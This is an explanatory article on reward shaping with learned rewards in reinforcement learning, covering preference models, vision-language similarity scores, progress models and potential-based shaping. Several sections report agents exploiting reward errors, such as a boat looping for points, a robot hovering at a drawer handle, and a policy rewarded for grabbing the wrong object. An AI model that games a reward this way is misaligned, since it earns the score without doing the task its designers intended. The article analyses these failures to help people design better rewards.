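# Reward shaping with learned rewards in online reinforcement learning, and how agents over-optimise them

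## What reward shaping is, and why the shaping reward is often learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, so that the program gets useful feedback long before it can finish the task. In early work, designers wrote the extra reward by hand as a formula. Today it often comes from a model trained on data, such as people's judgements of behaviour or large collections of images paired with text. Learned rewards make shaping possible for tasks where nobody can write a formula, but they contain errors, and a program that trains on them for long enough can learn to exploit those errors.

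The agent is the program that learns. At each time step it observes a state (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the pixels of a game screen), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to increase its return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. In online reinforcement learning the agent keeps collecting new experience with its current policy, so every change in the policy also changes the data for the next update.

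### When every attempt earns the same

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to illustrate why sparse rewards are hard to learn from. A win earns +1, a loss −1 and a stalemate 0, and every move before the last earns 0, however good or bad it was. Every chess game at least ends in a result, but a robot that earns 1 for opening a drawer and 0 otherwise may fail thousands of times in a row. An attempt in which the gripper brushed the handle then has the same return as one in which the arm waved in the air, so the agent has no basis for preferring either.

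*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as applied to language models. GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and so is the update. If the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the agent needs 10,000 attempts on average before it has anything to learn from. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes how, when only a few goal states give reward, the gradient is almost flat and the updates resemble a random walk through the policy's parameters.

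Reward shaping adds a shaping reward F to the task reward R, which defines the task, so the agent trains on R + F. This can make the search much faster. The time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance, so ten short walks in sequence take about a tenth as long as one long walk over the same total distance. Huang and colleagues prove that rewards for sub-tasks can speed up the search by at most a factor equal to the number of segments into which they divide the path. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the sub-tasks lie along a path to the goal.

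### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report the best-known early failure of reward shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent learned online, first to balance a bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

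Klassen (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent moves along a short line of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. A step right then gives +2 and a step left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes right and back again. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, and heading for the goal is still the better policy. At γ = 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 and becomes the better policy.

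Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that lack the form F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is a score for how promising a state is. More recently, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many of them about agents that earned the reward as written without doing what it was meant to encourage. They chose the cases because they were interesting, so the collection doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

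The bicycle experiment measured progress towards the goal correctly, but its design was flawed because it rewarded only the steps that led towards the goal. A learned reward can have the same design flaw, and it can also score the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

### Human trainers, and three uses of what they teach

Designers accept the additional risk of a learned shaping reward because they cannot always write a formula for progress. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical hand-written score for a robot arm, the negative of its distance to the target object. This score requires the coordinates of both, and the designer has to know that distance is what matters. It is hard to write such a formula for a robot that folds a shirt in front of a camera, but people can often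 recognise progress on the task.

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in their 2009 paper *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative signals. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a reward function that predicts the signal for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. People with no programming skills could train agents this way, and nobody had to define a task reward. The agents improved quickly, but many agents that learned from the task reward eventually overtook them. Knox and Stone concluded in 2010 that the two signals complement each other, because the human signal is flawed but carries more information than the task reward, which is flawless by definition.

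TAMER used its learned reward in place of a task reward. That is one of three uses, and the risk differs between them.

In *replacement*, the agent trains only on the learned reward. If the reward model scores some wrong behaviour above the right one, a perfect optimiser will learn a wrong behaviour, and there is no other reward to correct the error.

In *shaping*, the agent trains on R + F, so the task reward R still counts. How much this protects against over-optimising the learned reward F depends on the relative sizes of the two. A single task reward of 1 at the end of an attempt has little influence if the agent can also earn a learned bonus of 0.5 at each of 200 steps, or 100 in total.

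The third use is *exploration guidance*, in which the learned reward influences which actions the agent tries but is never part of the reward it learns from. A bad reward model wastes experience and may steer the agent away from its first success, but the agent is not trained to maximise the model's score in place of the goal.

Knox and Stone made a rare direct comparison of all three uses in 2010. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb one of them. They took two reward models from a group of 19 trainers, the best one and one of middling quality, and tested eight ways of combining each with SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns to predict the return of each action. For shaping, they added the model's weighted prediction to the task reward and cut the weight by 2 per cent after every episode, so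 that about 13 per cent remained after 100 episodes. For exploration guidance, they either added the prediction to the agent's value estimates when choosing an action, or let the TAMER agent choose the action with a probability that shrank at the same rate.

These three methods all collected more task reward over 500 episodes than SARSA(λ) alone, and adding the prediction only when choosing an action did best. With the better reward model, only the two exploration methods also beat the plain TAMER agent on that measure. These results do not establish a general ranking, because the comparison covers one small task and Knox and Stone reported each method at its best setting. The learned signal's influence also decays in all three methods but not in the worst four, and this decay may have mattered as much as where they added the signal.

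The literature does not consistently separate these uses, partly because "shaping" has more than one meaning. Knox and Stone (2010) point out in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that in animal training, shaping means reinforcing successively better approximations of the target behaviour, while in reinforcement learning it more often means combining an extra signal with the environment's reward. TAMER is shaping in the animal-training sense, but counts as replacement in the terms used here. Ibrahim and colleagues define shaping in one passage as a modification that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and in another as the most common name for reward design methods in general. Results therefore need to be labelled by how the learned reward was used before they can be compared. If an agent behaves badly when a learned reward is its only reward, that does not show whether the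 same reward model would have caused harm as a bonus that fades over time.

### From trainers to pretrained models

A trainer who must watch every episode soon limits how fast the agent can learn, so one solution is to ask the trainer for less feedback. In 2016 an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to loop through three targets for points instead of finishing the race, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this. Preference models follow the same idea. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a model fitted to their choices scores everything else the agent does.

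Pretrained vision-language models, which are trained on images or video together with text, can score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction with little or no new labelling. *VLAW* (2026), a robot-learning system, is a recent example of replacement. Its reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, receives 16 frames of an attempt and judges whether the robot succeeded. The model's plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so the developers counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold sharply reduced the number of failures labelled as successes in a check against 40 hand-labelled attempts. The sample is small, and the check covers only the robot's behaviour at the time, which further training changes.

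Huang and colleagues studied shaping with the same family of models. In games and navigation tasks, they supplemented a sparse task reward with a score for how similar the agent's behaviour was to a written instruction. Their agents often did worse than agents given a novelty bonus, which carries no information about the task. A poor learning curve can have several causes, so a result like this needs a diagnosis.

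### Noise, stagnation and exploitation

Suppose that an agent trains with a learned reward and its success rate hardly moves. The reward may simply be noisy. Rad and colleagues work out what noise does when an imperfect checker replaces the task reward and marks each answer 1 or 0. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. Under GRPO the proportion p of wrong answers then changes at the rate

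dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right apart from J is positive, so J alone decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out; below zero, they take over. Training a small language model on Python problems with artificial noise reproduced the switch at J = 0.

A checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.6, and the agent still learns to give almost no wrong answers. It takes longer than with a perfect checker, and the gap widens as wrong answers become rarer. By the paper's late-stage formulas, reducing wrong answers to 1 per cent takes about two and a half times as long, and reducing them to 0.1 per cent takes about eight times as long. Training for longer or using a better checker can remedy this kind of noise.

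Stagnation is a different fault, and it can occur even when every score is correct. For example, a robot might earn 0.9 per step for holding its gripper next to a drawer handle, and a single reward of 1 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. The 0.9 is correct because the gripper is close to where it should be. But waiting there for 100 steps earns 90, so more training makes the agent better at waiting instead of teaching it to open the drawer.

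Even an accurate score that the agent cannot exploit in this way may worsen its performance. In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) added a hand-written bonus to Mountain Car for progress to the right, towards the goal, although the car must first back away to gain momentum. Early in training, the bonus cut the average time to the goal from 785 steps to 378. By the last fifth of the run, the policy with the bonus needed 290 steps, while the policy without it needed 185.

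Exploitation requires a false positive, which is a high learned reward for behaviour that neither completes nor advances the task. Huang and colleagues explain that for the instruction "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", a similarity score may already be high once the agent has the tool. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their agents settled on the easiest actions that earned reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder ones that needed good timing. On a graph this looks like stagnation, but the agent is being rewarded for something it has not done. Huang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated rewards with only one kind of error at a time. False positives lowered the agents' final scores more than false negatives, where correct behaviour goes unrewarded.

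The formula for noise treats all wrong answers alike, so it can miss errors that an agent could exploit. Suppose the checker with J = 0.6 always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. The probability of acceptance is then 0.1 lower for correct answers than for that kind, and an agent that keeps sampling from its own policy will eventually produce more of it. The average error rate at the start of training doesn't reveal this problem, because such answers are still rare.

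*CriticHack* (2026) found a pattern of this sort in robot training. On a drawer task, one automatic success test gave a positive result for 73 per cent of real successes and 89 per cent of failures where the robot acted on the wrong object, so J for that pair was −0.16. Training the robot's policy on Robometer, a learned reward model, increased both successes and wrong-object failures, while training on the ground-truth reward increased only successes. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points, and an independent repetition with three more training runs per reward also showed an increase. A plot of the success rate alone would have shown the robot improving and missed the rise in wrong-object failures.

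## Obtaining the signal: preferences, similarity and progress

The mistakes in a learned reward depend largely on the data used to train it. Preference models learn from judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Similarity rewards compare an image of the current state with a description of the goal. Progress models learn from recordings to estimate how much of a task is complete at each moment. An agent can also rank its own attempts by the task reward and learn a denser reward from the ranking. In most of the experiments below, the agent trained on the learned reward alone, so the learned reward replaced the task reward instead of adding to it as a shaping reward would. Developers can obtain shaping rewards in the same ways.

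### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

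The reward model assigns a number to every step of a clip. Let S_A be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and S_B the sum over clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)).

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting its rewards to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

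loss = −[μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)].

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the reverse if they chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. It then predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. If they choose A, the loss is 0.31 and the correction widens the gap between the two totals. If they choose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction narrows the gap, almost three times as strongly. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the corrections cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

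If the fitted model adds 0.01 to the reward of every step, no comparison between clips of equal length changes, so the shift can't be detected from the data. When the model is used for shaping, however, that constant rewards the agent for making its attempts last longer. The size of the learned reward also partly reflects how consistent the labellers were, because near-unanimous labels produce a larger gap in reward between two clips than divided ones. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and a fixed spread, which worked because it was the only reward. Anyone who adds it to a task reward still has to decide how large it should be.

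*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the formula also treats people's errors as random, and that systematic bias can lead to a poor fit. For example, a labeller who always favours fast movement will teach the model to reward speed. The formula also implies that mistakes are extremely rare when one clip is far better, but people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. When the clips' totals differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss from one mistaken label from 10 to about 3.

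The method runs three processes at the same time. The agent collects experience and trains on the current reward model. The system picks pairs of clips from that experience and sends them to a person to compare. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, which changes the agent's reward. To choose informative pairs, the method trains several reward models on different samples of the labels and picks the pairs on which they disagree most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

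Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task, and the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, or between half an hour and five hours per task. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computation. Sometimes the labels were better feedback than the game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm.

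A preference model's errors typically appear in behaviour unlike the clips that people compared. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely, because the model had captured only part of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep labelling while the agent learns.

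### When a model does the labelling

Language models and vision-language models can answer the same questions in place of people. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 3 descriptions of two moments in a game or on a web page. They asked it to reason about both and pick the one that showed more progress, or neither. For images, they asked PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, whether each image satisfied the task. They then fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, as with human labels.

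Apart from the cost, the main change is that the errors tend to repeat. People make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a single model that misunderstands the task can give the same wrong answer thousands of times. Further labels then only fit the reward model more closely to the misunderstanding. On a simulated task where a robot sweeps an object into a hole, PaliGemma's preferences produced a success rate of only 15 per cent. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images of the task raised the rate substantially. Klissarov and colleagues also changed the colour code in the word game Wordle, after which the language model's feedback correlated very poorly with the true value of each position.

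Fresh labels are still needed when labelling is automatic. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewrote the labelling prompt to favour exploration over repetition. Performance collapsed when they collected all the labels before training, but held up when they collected labels during training and compared sequences of observations instead of single moments.

### Similarity to a written goal

A similarity reward needs no comparisons at all. It usually relies on a model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training pushes the two encoders to give an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings, and to give mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They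 rewarded the agent with the cosine similarity between the embedding g of that sentence and the embedding s of the current image:

R(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖).

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it requires one sentence per task and one pass through the image encoder for each observation.

An image of a kneeling robot also shows a floor, a background and the robot's colour, and all of these affect the score. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore wrote a second, neutral description, "a humanoid robot", as a baseline. They drew a line through the embeddings of the two sentences and gave less weight to anything that lies off it. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected reward is

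R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²,

where proj(s) is the point on the line closest to s. The formula is easier to read if we split the distance between image and goal into a part a along the line and a part d away from it. It then becomes 1 − ½(a² + (1 − α)²d²). At α = 0 this is the plain cosine score. At α = 0.5 the off-line part counts for a quarter as much, and at α = 1 it doesn't count at all. The line may not capture everything that matters about the task, and most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

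Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, using only the plain CLIP score as the reward. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time on five of them, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time on "hands on hips" and never on "arms crossed" or "standing on one leg". One of the researchers judged the videos, and for each pose they used the policy version with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. Crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell the two apart. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot, which has round feet. The kneeling policy's success rate rose from 36 per cent with the simulator's original colours and camera to 91 per cent with more realistic colours, and to 100 per cent once they had also moved the camera.

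Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures they saw to known limits of such models, including weak spatial reasoning. CLIP's training may explain this weakness, although their experiments did not test this. CLIP is trained to match each image to its own caption among many others. Most captions mention different things, so CLIP can usually find the right one by encoding that there is a cup and a plate, but not which is on top. "A cup on a plate" and "a plate on a cup" contain the same words, and if their embeddings are nearly the same, the rewards for the two arrangements are too.

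The same weakness means that the score can miss which object the instruction refers to. Suppose a robot is told to lift the red mug but lifts a blue one next to it. The image contains a robot, a raised mug and a red mug, but the encoder compresses all of this into a single vector, and the cosine score does not measure whether the raised mug is the red one. A single image also carries no history. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that two states can look alike but mean different things depending on what happened before. They regard scores from pretrained models that were not trained as reward models as a rough semantic guide, which often needs rescaling or a threshold before it can serve as a reward.

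### Progress measured by the clock

Progress models address the missing history by learning from video. In the usual labelling scheme, frame t of a successful demonstration lasting T frames gets the label t/T, so the middle frame gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. The model is then trained to predict the label from the instruction and the frames so far. Labelling takes almost no work, but somebody has to perform and trim the demonstrations. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, had to check sample recordings from each data source because some operators kept filming for several frames after the robot had finished.

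These labels are accurate only if every moment of a demonstration brings the task closer to completion. That is roughly true of a good demonstration, but a robot that is still learning gets stuck and drops things. A model trained only on rising labels has no examples of falling progress, and it may respond to signs that time has passed rather than to progress. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup that slips from the gripper as the robot moves it to a shelf. If the predicted progress keeps rising, the robot receives a positive shaping reward for the action that dropped the cup.

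Adding recordings of failures does not help if the labels stay the same, because the last frame of a failed attempt would also get a label of 1. Replacing those labels by hand is difficult, because somebody would have to judge progress in every frame and decide, for example, whether a dropped cup leaves the task 20 or 40 per cent complete.

### Teaching a progress model about failure

Liang and colleagues compare whole attempts, which avoids having to score progress in failed ones. Their model, Robometer, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It learns from time labels on successful demonstrations and also learns to choose which of two videos better carries out an instruction. To use a failed attempt in such a comparison, it is enough to know that a successful one is better.

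The researchers also made pairs artificially. They matched a video with the instruction for a different task and set its progress to 0. They also played part of a successful video backwards, so the robot appeared to undo its work. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length to guess which is better. Despite the mismatched instructions, training with Robometer as the reward model still increased wrong-object failures in the *CriticHack* experiment.

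Nie and colleagues object that a verdict on a whole attempt does not show when things went wrong. A failed attempt may have gone well until its last second, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. Their model, Event2Reward, keeps the time labels for smooth successes and adds comparisons between moments within the same attempt. Annotators mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers, without putting a number on it. For a drop followed by a recovery, the loss for a moment in between is

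[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²,

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative. Here p is the predicted progress at that moment, p_before and p_after are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a safety margin. Suppose that the model predicts 0.60 before the cup falls, 0.55 after the robot has picked it up again and 0.65 while it lies on the table. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.04, and it disappears only when the middle prediction falls to 0.45 or lower.

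This information takes more work to collect than time labels. Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 robot recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol annotated the events in two passes, people annotated every retained recording without seeing the model's labels, and third parties reviewed the disagreements. On one subset of 8,146 recordings, the human and machine labels agreed on the main type of event 88 per cent of the time. In a controlled test with the same underlying model, adding these local comparisons to time labels improved the robot's learning more than adding preferences between whole attempts, though the test covered only four simulated tasks. Other models, such as Robo-Dopamine, predict the change between two observations directly, but Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can build up when a system chains many such judgements.

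*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses time-based progress labels, but makes the prediction depend on the action in progress. The model predicts the remaining share of the task as a negative number, −(T − t)/T, which is the usual time label minus 1. A separate classifier first identifies the current action from a list of 21 basic ones, such as pouring or pulling, with a further class for anything else. The model then uses different parts of the progress network depending on the result. The training input also includes a few frames of rewound video, to discourage the model from merely counting time.

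The other change is in the data. People label about 100 attempts by the robot's starting policy, once, so the model also learns from the mistakes this robot makes. On held-out demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, against 0.034 without the action classifier. General-purpose reward models, including Robometer, scored the robot's own attempts too highly. Fine-tuning Robometer on the ten tasks helped considerably, but it still did worse than much smaller models that Chen and colleagues had trained from scratch on those tasks. The comparison favours SARM2, which learned from the same ten tasks, while Robometer is meant to score tasks outside its training data. Still, it suggests that some data from the task helps more than a larger model.

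### Rankings from the agent's own task reward

Whereas all of these signals bring in outside information, *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) uses only what the agent already receives. The algorithm stores the agent's attempts and ranks them by their return under the sparse task reward. It then fits a reward model to pairs of attempts with the Bradley–Terry loss, which trains it to give the better attempt a higher total reward. The agent trains on this denser reward, and the algorithm updates the reward model on the growing collection of attempts after every 1,000 steps of experience.

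Memarian and colleagues prove that, in an environment where each action always has the same result, two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible attempts in the same order. This can fail when results are random. Suppose a safe action always yields a return of 1, and a risky one yields 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky action is better, averaging 1.5. A learned reward that replaces the returns 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 1 and 1.2 keeps their order, but the risky action now averages 0.6, so the agent will choose the safe one.

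The researchers tested the method on six simulated walking and swimming tasks, where they withheld the normal reward and delivered it every 20 steps. Agents learned faster than with the delayed reward on all six tasks, and on five they learned about as quickly as with the original, immediate reward. This setting is easier than a task that rewards only success, because even a random policy produces better and worse attempts when rewards arrive every 20 steps. If only success is rewarded, the algorithm has nothing to rank until the agent first succeeds, so the method can't be relied on to produce the first success, though it can make better use of early ones.

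### A comparison of four signals

Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model: fitting a reward to the model's preferences, as described above; asking the model for a score from 0 to 5; having it write code that computes a reward; and taking the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the observation and the goal. The tests covered web pages, Wordle, NetHack and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. The agents received no task reward, so the results are about replacing that reward rather than adding to it.

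Preferences were the only signal that worked in all four settings. Asking for a score worked nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. The generated code depended on extra help, such as an expert demonstration. With camera images as input, code written by GPT-4o led to a 0 per cent success rate without a demonstration and 79 per cent with one. Embedding similarity performed worst of the four signals.

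The last result may partly reflect the choice of encoder. Klissarov and colleagues used a small sentence encoder for text, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues could teach their humanoid to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. The ranking is good evidence that preferences are the safer default, but weaker evidence of how well similarity can work at its best.

### What offline accuracy measures tell a user

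Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually check a reward model on stored data first. A common check for progress models takes videos of successful attempts and measures the correlation between predicted progress and time. The weakness of this measure is that a clock would get a perfect score. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Their results for three versions of Robometer, on recordings from places that were not in the training data, show how far the two measures can diverge:

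| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Average score gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Time labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Time labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.31 means that about 66 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82 per cent. The correlation with time hardly changes. On a separate set of robot failures, the two measures ranked two models in opposite orders. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on that set had a higher correlation with time than Robometer without fine-tuning (0.73 against 0.65), but it barely distinguished good attempts from bad ones (a τ of 0.10 against 0.44).

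The ranking measure is closer to what an agent needs. On two simulated tasks, the version of Robometer that ranked attempts best also led to the fastest learning. But a better offline score does not show when a reward becomes good enough. Rocamonde and colleagues measured the distance between CLIP's rewards and human labels for the kneeling task. The distance shrank smoothly as the CLIP models got larger, and nothing in the curve marked the point where the trained policies' success rate would jump. That rate was 0 per cent for the three smaller models and 100 per cent for the largest.

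Stored data also covers only behaviour that somebody has already recorded. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37 per cent of the comparisons to check each reward model. This check can detect a model that has memorised its labels, but it cannot show how the model will score an endless rally in Pong if none of the clips contains one.

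## Attaching the signal without changing the task

A learned reward gives a score to each state, but a developer must decide how to turn that score into a shaping reward. A poor choice can give the agent more reward for leaving the task unfinished than for completing it, as happened with the robot waiting at the drawer handle. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one method, potential-based shaping, does not change which policies are best for the task.

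### Three ways to pay for the same score

Suppose a robot has to put a peg into a hole. It starts in state A, with the peg on the table, and a progress model gives this state a score of 0. One step takes the robot to state B, with the peg just above the hole and a score of 0.8. From B it can hover, which keeps it in B, or try to insert the peg. With probability p the insertion succeeds, and the robot earns the task reward of 1 and the episode ends with a score of 1. Otherwise, the peg rolls off the table and the episode ends with a score of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the returns below are measured from A unless stated otherwise.

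Without shaping, hovering is worth 0 because it never earns the task reward. Trying to insert the peg is worth 0.9p, so the robot should try even if its chance of success is small.

The simplest shaping rule adds the score of the new state to the task reward at every step. Hovering then earns 0.8 per step forever, a discounted return of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. A robot that is certain to insert the peg earns 0.8 on the first step and 2 on the second (the task reward plus the goal's score), a discounted return of 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. Hovering has the higher return, so the best policy is never to insert the peg.

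A second rule rewards only changes in the score. Hovering now earns 0.8 once and nothing afterwards, while certain success is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.88. But a failed insertion now subtracts the 0.8 the robot has already earned. Measured from B, an attempt is worth 1.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = 2p − 0.8, and hovering is worth 0. The robot should try only if its chance of success is above 0.4. Early in training its chance may be far lower, and hovering gives it no practice at inserting pegs.

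This threshold depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed insertion put the robot back at A instead of ending the episode, the robot could earn the 0.8 again on the next step. Trying would then give a higher expected return than not trying at any chance of success above about 0.06. The plain difference is therefore most harmful in tasks where a mistake ends the episode.

Potential-based shaping adds a reward F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is the score, except that Φ is 0 in every state that ends the episode. The first step gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each step of hovering then gives 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, and these losses eventually cancel the 0.72. A successful insertion gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a failed one gives −0.8, so an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 0.72 + 0.9(p − 0.8) = 0.9p. Each option is therefore worth what it was without shaping.

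| Shaping rule | Return from hovering | Return from an attempt | The attempt is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9p | p > 0 |
| Score at every step | 8 | 0.8 + 1.8p | never |
| Plain difference in score | 0.8 | 0.08 + 1.8p | p > 0.4 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0.9p | p > 0 |

The last two rules differ only by a factor of γ, and rearranging the formula shows what that factor does:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

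Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. Potential-based shaping rewards progress but subtracts a small fraction of the score at every step. Without that subtraction, an agent that discounts future rewards benefits from making progress early and losing it late or never. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that over an endless attempt, rewarding the plain difference in score is equivalent, apart from a constant, to giving the score itself as a reward at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. In the example, 1 − γ is 0.1, so hovering is worth 0.8 instead of 8.

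If an agent doesn't discount, γ = 1 and the two formulas are identical. The problem arises when the shaping formula and the agent use different values of γ. Robot developers can cause this mismatch by accident when they change how often the robot acts. A robot that acts 10 times per second with γ = 0.99 needs a γ of about 0.998 at 50 actions per second to discount rewards at the same rate per second, and the shaping formula needs the new value too.

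### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. Such a process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Suppose we replace R with R + F. If there is a function Φ of the state such that F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every step from a state s to the next state s′, then the new task has the same optimal policies as the original. This holds even if Φ is inaccurate or doesn't measure progress.

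The proof adds up the shaping rewards along an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the first three are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. After T steps, only the ends of the sum remain:

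γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows. If the task does end, giving the final state a potential of 0 removes the term. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on anything it does. A policy with expected return V from state s has an expected return of V − Φ(s) with shaping. Shaping changes every policy's return from s by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

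Klassen points out that the result therefore also covers policies that are good but not optimal. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the optimum is still 0.05 below it after shaping. This matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

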